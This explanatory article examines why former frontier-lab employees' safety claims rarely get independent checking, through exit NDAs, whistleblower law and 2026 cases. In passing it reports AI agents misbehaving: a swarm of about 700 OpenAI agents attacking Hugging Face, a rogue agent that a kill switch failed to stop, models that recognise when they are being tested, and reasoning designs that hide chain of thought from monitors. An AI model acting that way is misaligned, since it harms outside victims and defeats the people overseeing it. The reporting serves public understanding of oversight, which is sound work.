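# Why claims by former AI lab employees so rarely get independent verification

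## What do departing employees claim, and which claims could anyone check?

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, usually taken to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, a number of their researchers and managers have resigned or lost their jobs and then publicly criticised how their former employer handles the technology's risks. A departure claim is a factual statement or judgement about a lab's conduct by a former employee. Some of these claims concern a particular event or decision and could be settled with a log or an email, while others concern attitudes or the future. Press coverage tends to present them together as one warning from one insider, which makes it hard to tell how many have been checked or could be.

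### Who leaves, and why people listen

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk. In May 2024, OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. They were Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist. By late August at least eight more researchers had left, including another co-founder, John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). Miles Brundage, who led work on the company's readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks), left that October. Gizmodo listed these exits when Johannes Heidecke, a later head of safety, also left.

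Leaving a lab is not in itself a claim. Former employees who explain why they left get a hearing because they have seen systems and decisions that outsiders have not, and some have made sacrifices to speak. The size of their audiences varies far more than what they say. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", reached about a million in two days. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September, his post passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times before. He attributes the difference largely to timing, because the public had by then turned against data centres. He also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's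 term for a belief that becomes more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so a post's view count is not evidence for or against its claims.

### Where the records are

The employer holds almost all the evidence that could settle a departing employee's claim. A lab tests its models on computers it controls, and the logs stay there. Its managers divide computing power ("compute") among teams, and outsiders do not see the allocation. Managers use meetings and internal messages to decide whether a model is ready to launch. Coxon complained that the last stage of the AI race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", an office messaging service where much of the evidence would also be.

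Outsiders can see the launch dates, announcements, and system cards (safety reports that accompany new models) that the lab chooses to publish. Employees who leave lose access to everything else, and exit agreements may limit what they can repeat. Taking documents with them is also risky. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* mentions that OpenAI has dismissed three researchers for policy violations involving sensitive information. Whatever the details, those dismissals may discourage colleagues from taking documents.

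### What counts as checking

Independent verification means confirmation or refutation by a record or witness that depends on neither the claimant's word nor the lab's. An internal email can qualify, even though a lab employee wrote it, if it predates the dispute and the lab did not select it to support its case. Press statements do not qualify, and neither do newspaper articles that repeat the former employee's account. Such articles sometimes add errors. Coxon spent four months at Anthropic, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but NDTV reported three years, apparently by counting his time at OpenAI. Financial Express attributed to Anthropic one of its researchers' personal estimate of the risk of human extinction.

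Five labels describe where a claim stands. It is *confirmed by a record* if a document, log or similar trace shows it is true, *admitted by the lab* if the company has conceded it, and *corroborated by other insiders* if colleagues in a position to know say the same. It is *contradicted* if a record or an independent witness conflicts with it. Otherwise it is *untested*. A bare denial leaves a claim untested because it is only the lab's word. An admission is also the lab's word, so on the strict definition it is not independent verification, but companies seldom concede damaging things that are false, so for most purposes an admission settles the fact. A colleague who read the same email can corroborate a claim about what it said, but one who only shares the worry adds another opinion.

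### Five kinds of claim

What it would take to earn one of these labels depends on what sort of thing the former employee has asserted.

| Kind of claim | A typical question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A document's contents | Does the exit contract forbid criticism? | The contract |
| An event | Did a model get out of its test environment? | System logs, or a witness who saw it |
| A resource allocation | Did a team get the compute that the lab promised? | Usage records, read against the promise |
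| A motive or culture | Do managers put launches ahead of safety? | No single record; messages and past decisions are evidence |
| A forecast | Will people lose control of AI by 2030? | Only time, and perhaps not even that |

A record could settle claims of the first three kinds. A resource claim is a little harder to check than the other two, because a usage figure alone cannot show that a team got too little. The figure has to be compared with something, such as a promise or a refused request.

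Claims about an employer's motive can't be checked even when there are plenty of records. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she had opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee. She called this "absolutely false", and OpenAI said that her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, according to CNN (2026), which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The firing is undisputed, and the personnel file would show whether a complaint existed and whether it came before or after her objections. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show why the decision-makers fired her, because a real complaint can also be a pretext.

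### Leike, May 2024

Leike posted his reasons for leaving on X. The line that was widely repeated was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and Goldman and Kahn (2024) used it for their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. In the same thread, which Lawfare quotes at more length, he wrote that for some months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". The thread contains both a judgement about culture and a complaint about resources, but the headline used only the judgement about culture, which no record can settle.

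Unusually, the compute complaint can be measured against a public pledge. When OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date. Checking whether the team went short would require monthly records of what it requested and received. To check whether OpenAI broke its pledge, someone would also need to know how much compute the company had secured by that day and what the pledge covered. OpenAI has since said that it always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, over several years. On that reading, the company could have kept its pledge while Leike's team struggled for compute. In the lines above, Leike claimed only that the team struggled. His word alone leaves the complaint untested, though later press reporting on the pledge is relevant to it.

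The culture claim is harder to verify. OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as its two leaders had left, and Lawfare's commentary concludes that the best explanation is that the company no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That inference is reasonable, but a company might also break up a team because its leaders have left and other groups can absorb its members. The dissolution alone doesn't show which explanation is right. In principle, evidence about how often safety staff asked for a delay and got it, how long they had to test each model, and what became of the team's projects could make one explanation much more likely, though it wouldn't prove it.

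TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* argued that the complaints emerging in 2024 reflected unease about process and a fear that OpenAI, as it operated, might overlook future dangers. It contrasted this with the popular theory that Sutskever had seen a frightening secret breakthrough. If the article is right, the complaints are harder to verify, because the evidence is spread across hundreds of small decisions, none of which need look damning, whereas a secret breakthrough would have left documents.

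### Coxon, September 2026

Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned. South First's *‘AI could kill us all by the end of the decade’* (2026) reprints most of the thread, which contains several kinds of claims.

The most famous claim is that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Like claims about motive and culture, this one is about what people think, but here the people in question can speak for themselves, and some did. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the risk above 10 percent within the next decade. Two more of the company's safety researchers,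 Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". So other insiders have corroborated the claim, within limits. All three work on safety at one company, where one would expect to find worried people, and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, while Coxon's deadline is about four years off. An open letter of July 2026 is broader but weaker evidence. In it, over 1,100 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, a request a person could sign without expecting AI to kill anyone.

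Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press and that "I hear the same people express fear privately." This is a claim about conversations, so messages or another person who was present could settle it. He named nobody, so it remains untested. Hubinger's candour in public cannot show what executives say in private.

Coxon also claims that both companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Their training plans and the share of compute they spend on automating AI research would show how far this is true. Some of the evidence is already public. On the day of Coxon's post, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's own account therefore supports the claim that it is moving fast, while "gambling with our lives" is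 Coxon's judgement of that speed. He explains the race with claims about motive, saying that many people at OpenAI have not taken in the stakes, and that people at Anthropic have but believe no one else would act responsibly.

His own testimony against Anthropic is milder than the thread suggests. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The allegation that a reader might most want to check is therefore a prediction, not a report of something that happened. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly notes that he did not call the safety work at either company fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it.

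Journalists complained that there was nothing to check. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted screenshots, emails and examples of leaders who had disregarded a warning. She quotes the correspondent Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" because he had disclosed no non-public information. That description is fair, but it is less fair to fault Coxon for it, since most of what he alleged is not the kind of thing documents could prove, and he did not accuse Anthropic of a specific wrong and then decline to prove it. Forlini saw some use in the vagueness, which might make it easier for others to speak without the burden of proof.

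She also gave him credit for giving up money. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have become his to keep, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. The sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, but it doesn't show whether he is right.

Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, made the most checkable statement in the exchange, writing that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anyone with access to its research plans could check this.

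### Robinson, October 2026

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for more than three years. He led its transparency work on safety, helped draft its Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. On October 3, 2026, The Atlantic published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Although the title is about culture, more of the essay can be checked than of Coxon's thread.

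Robinson's essay cites the "swarm" of OpenAI agents, AI programs that act without step-by-step human direction, that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Because the attack had an outside victim, OpenAI did not hold all the evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, 2026, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then published a technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the number of agents involved at about 700 in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026). OpenAI has therefore admitted the claim, and a record confirms it. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* describes a second incident from the essay, in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. That incident had no outside victim with its own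 logs, so checking it would require OpenAI's records of when staff sent the stop command and what the agent did next.

Robinson generalises from these cases that such incidents are "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate". Someone could test whether they are typical by counting incidents and near misses at several labs, if the labs opened their incident logs. The claim that speed and flexibility cause them is a judgement about culture.

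He also writes that labs deploy frontier AI with "far less redundancy and rigor" than nuclear plants or aviation. Much of this claim is about engineering, though it sounds like one about culture. An inspector could ask how many independent safeguards separate a test agent from the open internet, whether one person's mistake can disable them all, and who must approve a run before it begins. The answers are in design documents and procedures, so the claim mostly belongs to the first kind in the table.

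Robinson objects to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's own term for releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He thinks trial and error has become too dangerous and the company disagrees, but this objection raises no factual dispute. He also writes that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to reach "the level of care that I believe is needed". The pace can be measured, since launch dates are public and the lab knows how many days its testers had. The needed level of care is his own standard, as he says.

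OpenAI answered that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Someone could check this claim too, since pauses and delayed launches have dates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, notes that the company had shelved the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model that same week after the model failed internal safety tests. OpenAI has therefore held back a model at least once, but Robinson's complaint is about how the company behaves the rest of the time.

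### Forecasts as expert judgement

All three men say or imply something about the future, and critics raise the more basic objection that warnings of extinction are unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. Financial Express reported the point alongside Robinson's resignation. The critics are mostly right that these warnings can't be checked. Suppose Hubinger's estimate is 10 percent and the decade passes safely. That wouldn't show he was wrong, since he gave the safe outcome a 90 percent chance. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to check his estimate. Nobody can build a track record for extinction forecasts the way a weather forecaster can by giving a chance of rain every morning. Within months, people can check whether it rained on a tenth of the days when she said 10 percent.

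Forecasts of AI catastrophe are expert judgements, and I think listeners should weigh them as they weigh other expert judgements about unrepeatable events, by asking what the expert has seen, how he reasons, what he stands to gain and whether his peers agree. Hinton has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, says there is about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies. Coxon told the New York City Council that loss of control was more likely than not on the current path, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*. These estimates cover somewhat different events, and they come from people who chose to speak, while a researcher who thinks the danger negligible has less reason to resign over it. They support the view that well-informed people take the risk seriously, but not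 any particular number.

Outsiders can check the observations behind a forecast. Coxon told Axios that today's models "know when they're being tested" and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If so, a safety test may not show how a model behaves outside it, which is one reason for his pessimism. But his claim is about current models, so test transcripts would either support or contradict it. An outside evaluator with access to the models could also run new tests without relying on Coxon or Anthropic.

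### Has anyone kept count?

The coverage of Coxon and Robinson cites no count of how often departing employees' claims are confirmed. Lichtenberg comes closest, but he counts departures and statements, calling Coxon's exit "at least the fifth" notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from frontier labs since 2023. Gizmodo's timeline covers departed safety leaders at a single company. Neither tracks what became of the claims. A count that does may exist outside the press, but without one, nobody can say what percentage of the claims are confirmed.

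Anyone counting how many of these claims have been confirmed must first choose whether to count people or claims. Counted by person, Coxon is one entry, and it is unclear how to label him. Counted by claim, his thread contains one that colleagues corroborated, an untested one about private conversations, and several forecasts that no lab disclosure could test. Including the forecasts would make confirmation look rare even if every lab opened its files. Without them, the count covers only claims about documents, events and allocations, and a low confirmation rate would partly reflect who can see the records.

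## What may a former employee lawfully disclose?

A former employee of a frontier lab may usually say publicly that she thinks AI is dangerous. But contracts and trade-secret law restrict her from disclosing the details that would let outsiders check her claims, such as a test result, a date or the text of a message. Several laws make exceptions, though nearly all of these are for people who report to an official in confidence.

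### Four restraints

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids sharing confidential information. NDAs are common in the tech industry and usually still apply after an employee leaves. A typical one covers whatever the company has not published, including test scores, launch schedules, internal messages and how compute is allocated. It does not restrict opinions or public facts. A former employee with an ordinary NDA may call a launch reckless, but she may not cite the internal score that made her think so.

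A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even criticism based on public facts. Someone who has signed one could not safely endorse a published newspaper article that criticizes her old employer. If she breaks the clause, the company can sue her for damages or ask a court to order her to stop.

A lab can use vested equity, meaning company shares or units that an employee has already earned, to make people sign these contracts and keep to them. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. While a lab is private, its staff cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange and often have to wait for a tender offer, a buying round that the company controls. A lab could therefore hurt a former employee by leaving her out of the next round, even if it cancelled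 none of her shares.

Trade-secret law applies even to people who have signed nothing. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue a person who discloses one without authorisation, and a court can double the damages if the person acted wilfully and maliciously. Model weights (the numbers that training produces and a model runs on) are an obvious example. The fact that management skipped a test is a much more doubtful one, since a rival gains little by knowing it, though the design of the test might qualify. An NDA would probably cover both the weights and the skipped test, so a former employee can break her contract by revealing a fact that isn't a trade secret.

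### The labs' case for confidentiality

Labs have good reasons to keep much of this information private, and security is probably the best of them. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without its maker's safeguards. Some lawmakers want labs to guard more closely against their own staff. In September 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet personnel, limit insider threats and prevent the theft of weights (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). Banks said that America's adversaries were trying to steal its "most sensitive technology".

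Competition is another reason to limit disclosure. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) favour stronger protection for people who speak up, but accept that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees "steal from their former employers with impunity" and pass technical secrets to competitors. Disclosure can also compromise users' privacy, because a log that proves a safety failure may contain someone's private conversation with a chatbot. Some safety evidence is also dangerous in itself. For example, a transcript of a model planning a cyberattack may show others how to get it to do so.

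A lab can also argue that the person complaining saw only part of the decision. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, advises companies that whistleblowers may have valid concerns but lack the context of competing priorities. That is a fair reason to hear the company's side before believing a complaint, but a poor reason to prevent the complaint.

These arguments justify trade-secret law and a reasonably narrow NDA. They are weaker grounds for barring reports to a regulator who keeps the material confidential, and they hardly support non-disparagement clauses, since criticism based on public facts doesn't expose model weights or users' private information. A company may fairly pay a departing employee to settle a dispute quietly, but OpenAI offered departing employees nothing for their silence except equity they had already earned.

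### OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024

On May 17, 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as saying that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the NDA existed would breach it. People had been speculating about why nobody who left would explain the resignations, and the agreement was a plain reason for their silence.

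Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, potentially worth millions of dollars. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which reprints the opening of a later Vox story, calls the provision severe and fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

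Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on X the next day. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it, and apologised. He wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

The following Wednesday, Vox published a second story based on hundreds of pages from former employees and reproduced the most important ones. One was a separation letter under which the recipient was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep vested "Units", OpenAI's form of equity. A release of claims is normally just a promise not to sue, but the document people then had to sign at OpenAI also contained the lifelong restrictions. In two of the cases Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days.

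Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed the letter. In a message to staff, which the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month before. Altman signed the incorporation documents, dated April 10, 2023, of the holding company that handled employees' equity. Those documents gave OpenAI very wide power to cancel a former employee's units or stop her from selling them.

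OpenAI then said it was contacting former employees to tell them that their vested equity was safe and that it released them from their non-disparagement obligations, according to Best of AI's *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*, a summary of the Vox reporting. The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. OpenAI also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

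OpenAI admitted using equity to buy silence, and documents confirmed it. The admission took a day, and publication of the documents took five. Leike's complaint about compute, made the same week, remains untested. Both claims were specific, but every departing employee received a copy of the exit papers, while the compute records stayed on OpenAI's systems when Leike left. A reporter could compare copies of the exit papers from several people. OpenAI had written the text itself before any dispute arose, so it could hardly call the papers misleading. Anyone who refused to sign still had the unsigned document and was not bound by its secrecy clause.

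Two of the company's claims are harder to assess. The first is that Altman did not know about the provision. Gizmodo took the leaked documents to suggest that he did. His signature shows that he approved the holding company's papers, which makes his denial less convincing. But chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and the signature does not show that he had read the passage or knew that staff were using it as a threat. The second claim, that OpenAI never took back anyone's vested equity, is also unproven. The documents show that the company had the power to do so and threatened to use it, but it may never have carried out the threat.

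### The "Right to Warn" letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who left in 2024, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

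Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried the letter's signatories were not illegal. Releasing people from one company's contract could not fix that problem. The signatories asked labs to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risks, to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns to boards, regulators and independent bodies, and to tolerate open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets. They also asked labs not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last request is the most ambitious, because it would permit disclosures that journalists and the public could check. No US law gives AI employees that right.

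### What the law allows people to report

| Law | Who may receive the report | What it may be about |
|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | An official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court, under seal | A suspected breach of law |
| Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC | A possible breach of securities law |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | An authority, or someone at the company with power to act | A breach of a statute, rule or regulation |
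| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power to act | A danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | A public body or a supervisor | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive, through the AI Act | The company, an authority and, on conditions, the public | A breach of the AI Act |

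Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person who reveals a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she does it in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity does not excuse breaking into a computer to get the information, and it does not protect her job. Because it depends on her suspecting a violation of law, it doesn't clearly cover a report about conduct she thinks is dangerous but legal.

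Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Unlike most protections, it lets the SEC penalise a company for imposing a silencing agreement even if the agreement never silenced anyone. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of such cases in its 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements in July 2024. But a skipped safety test is a securities matter only if the company misled investors about it. Debevoise also reports that the SEC has since given cases under the rule less emphasis.

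SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026 and added whistleblower protections specific to AI labs. A developer may not use a contract to prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, or retaliate against the employee for making one. A report can be protected even if the developer has broken no law, provided its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The statute lists the ways this could happen, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, but Ganz and Koch think the list should have been left open. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

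SB 53 protects only employees whose work is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company would have to rely on the general labour code. It does not expressly cover former employees, so reporting before resigning is safest. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), two whistleblower lawyers object that the law does not expressly let whistleblowers recover money for economic harm or distress. The same article describes SB 53 as barring agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly. That seems inconsistent with the statute's list of recipients, which includes neither the press nor the public. Ganz and Koch want broad protection but advise American lawmakers against covering public disclosure because it would be "unprecedented in the US".

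European law is more generous. The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblowing Directive, which protects former workers, to reports about breaches of the Act, with effect from August 2, 2026 on the Act's original timetable. An authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. If it takes no appropriate action in that time, the person can go public and remain protected. She can also go public immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. In either case, she must be reporting a breach of EU law. A researcher in San Francisco with a Californian contract probably could not rely on the directive, since an American court would have little reason to apply it against her employer.

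One weakness of all these laws is that many people don't know what they may do. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that they are unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold point out that the prospect of being sued could still stop people who do know and might win in court. Non-citizens may have more to lose, since losing a job can end their right to stay in the country.

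### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. That would address the main complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter. The threshold is also lower than SB 53's, because a whistleblower would not have to argue that 50 people might die.

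Under the bill, workers could not sign away their protections, so a lab could not use an NDA or a non-disparagement clause against someone who made a protected report. The bill would also keep retaliation claims out of forced arbitration, a private process that many employment contracts require in place of a lawsuit. This could matter a great deal for verification, because arbitration usually produces no public record, while a lawsuit produces public filings and may force the employer to hand over internal documents. A worker who won could get her job back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

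The bill would leave some of the pressure to stay silent in place. Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom runs a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, call it the strongest proposal so far but point out that it helps people only after they have spoken. Labs could keep writing unenforceable NDAs, because the bill has no equivalent of Rule 21F-17 that would make imposing one an offence. It is also unclear whether cancelling someone's equity counts as retaliation under the bill, and Sayidali and colleagues suggest one sentence to fix that. The bill would not protect unpaid outside testers, whose access a lab can withdraw. Nor would it protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and it probably wouldn't cover reports about highly speculative future harms, as Bullock and Arnold note.

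Congress had not passed the bill by late 2026. Grassley tried to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, a procedure that a single objection can block (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026), but it was still pending on November 5 (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which lawmakers were still negotiating at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce the proposal.

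### A researcher who knows that a test was skipped

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests new models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Her lab promised in its published safety framework to run this test before every major launch. Her manager cancels the test to meet a launch date, and the lab then states in the system card that it followed the framework. She has an ordinary NDA and no non-disparagement clause. She objects internally without success and decides to leave.

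She can tell the California attorney general almost everything. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and forbids materially false statements about whether they comply with it. She has reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke this law, so both SB 53 and the general labour code cover her report. She can describe the test's design and the earlier scores, even if they are trade secrets, because she is reporting a suspected violation to an official in confidence. She would do well to see a lawyer first, which the trade-secret immunity also allows, and to report while she is still an employee. The attorney general could then demand the test logs and the messages about the launch, and question the manager. Those records would probably settle the claim, though the public might never learn the result.

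If the lab had never promised to run the test, her position would be weaker. Skipping it might then be legal, and she would have to argue that the launch created a danger large enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53. She might well fail, because the missing test would have measured that danger. Under Grassley's bill, she could report a substantial and specific danger without proving a breach of law or a risk of mass casualties, but she would still need something more definite than the absence of a test.

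Telling a journalist is riskier. No American whistleblower law clearly protects that conversation, and her NDA almost certainly covers the fact that the lab skipped the test. If she tells the journalist anyway, he could ask her former colleagues whether they remember the cancelled test and put the allegation to the lab. Two colleagues who were in the meeting could corroborate her claim. An email from the manager cancelling the test could confirm it, but copying that email is the riskiest thing she could do. She could lawfully point the journalist to the published framework and the system card, and suggest that he ask the lab for the date of the test.

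She can safely tell the public that she resigned because she thinks the lab launches models too quickly. A non-disparagement clause like OpenAI's old one would prohibit even that. Readers could compare the launch dates and look for the test's results in the system card, but if the results were missing, they could not tell whether the lab had left them out or never run the test. If she posts the specific allegation, the lab can sue her for breach of contract. It might prefer not to, because the lawsuit could force it to produce the test records. Without a lawsuit or a leak, readers have only her word and the system card, so they cannot verify the claim.

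Forlini wanted screenshots and emails from Coxon, but a former employee who provided such material would risk a lawsuit. The safest public statement is therefore a vague one that nobody can check. As a result, a researcher whose lab really did skip a test may sound much like a colleague who just disliked the pace.

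## Why does a lab's reply seldom settle a claim?

The lab in that example could quickly end the doubt by publishing the test log or the manager's email. Labs usually reply with a statement instead, and unless the lab admits the claim is true, readers have only its word against the former employee's.

### The usual replies

A company may decline to comment or leave awkward questions unanswered. Outsiders can learn very little from this, because lawyers give a company much the same advice whether or not it has done wrong.

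Another common reply is a general commitment to safety. After Leike complained in May 2024 that his team had been short of compute, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a joint note on X. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes their promise to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They added that it was fine if the safety bar delayed releases, but they gave no compute figures. A lab could make the same reply to any safety complaint, so it doesn't help to judge a particular one.

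A denial is more useful when it is specific enough to be proven false. For example, a single former employee with a cancellation notice could refute Altman's claim that OpenAI never took back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI's denial that it fired Beiermeister over issues she had raised is much harder to refute, because it concerns a motive.

Some labs point to an internal investigation. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, the company had the law firm WilmerHale review the episode, and in March 2024 it published a summary but not the evidence. The review found that his "conduct did not mandate removal", which could be true even if he had behaved badly. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Such a review is better evidence than a press officer's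 denial, because the investigators see internal records. But the company chooses what they investigate and how much of their findings to publish.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI, October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation company Apollo Research, tested whether models behave as their developers intend. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

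Korbak and Balesni particularly wanted OpenAI to stay able to read its models' chain of thought, the notes a reasoning model writes before it answers, which staff can search for signs of deception. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer and write less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

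On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI was investigating a leak. The Wall Street Journal described what followed in a report that Hindustan Times also ran, as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

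Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators saw that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1.

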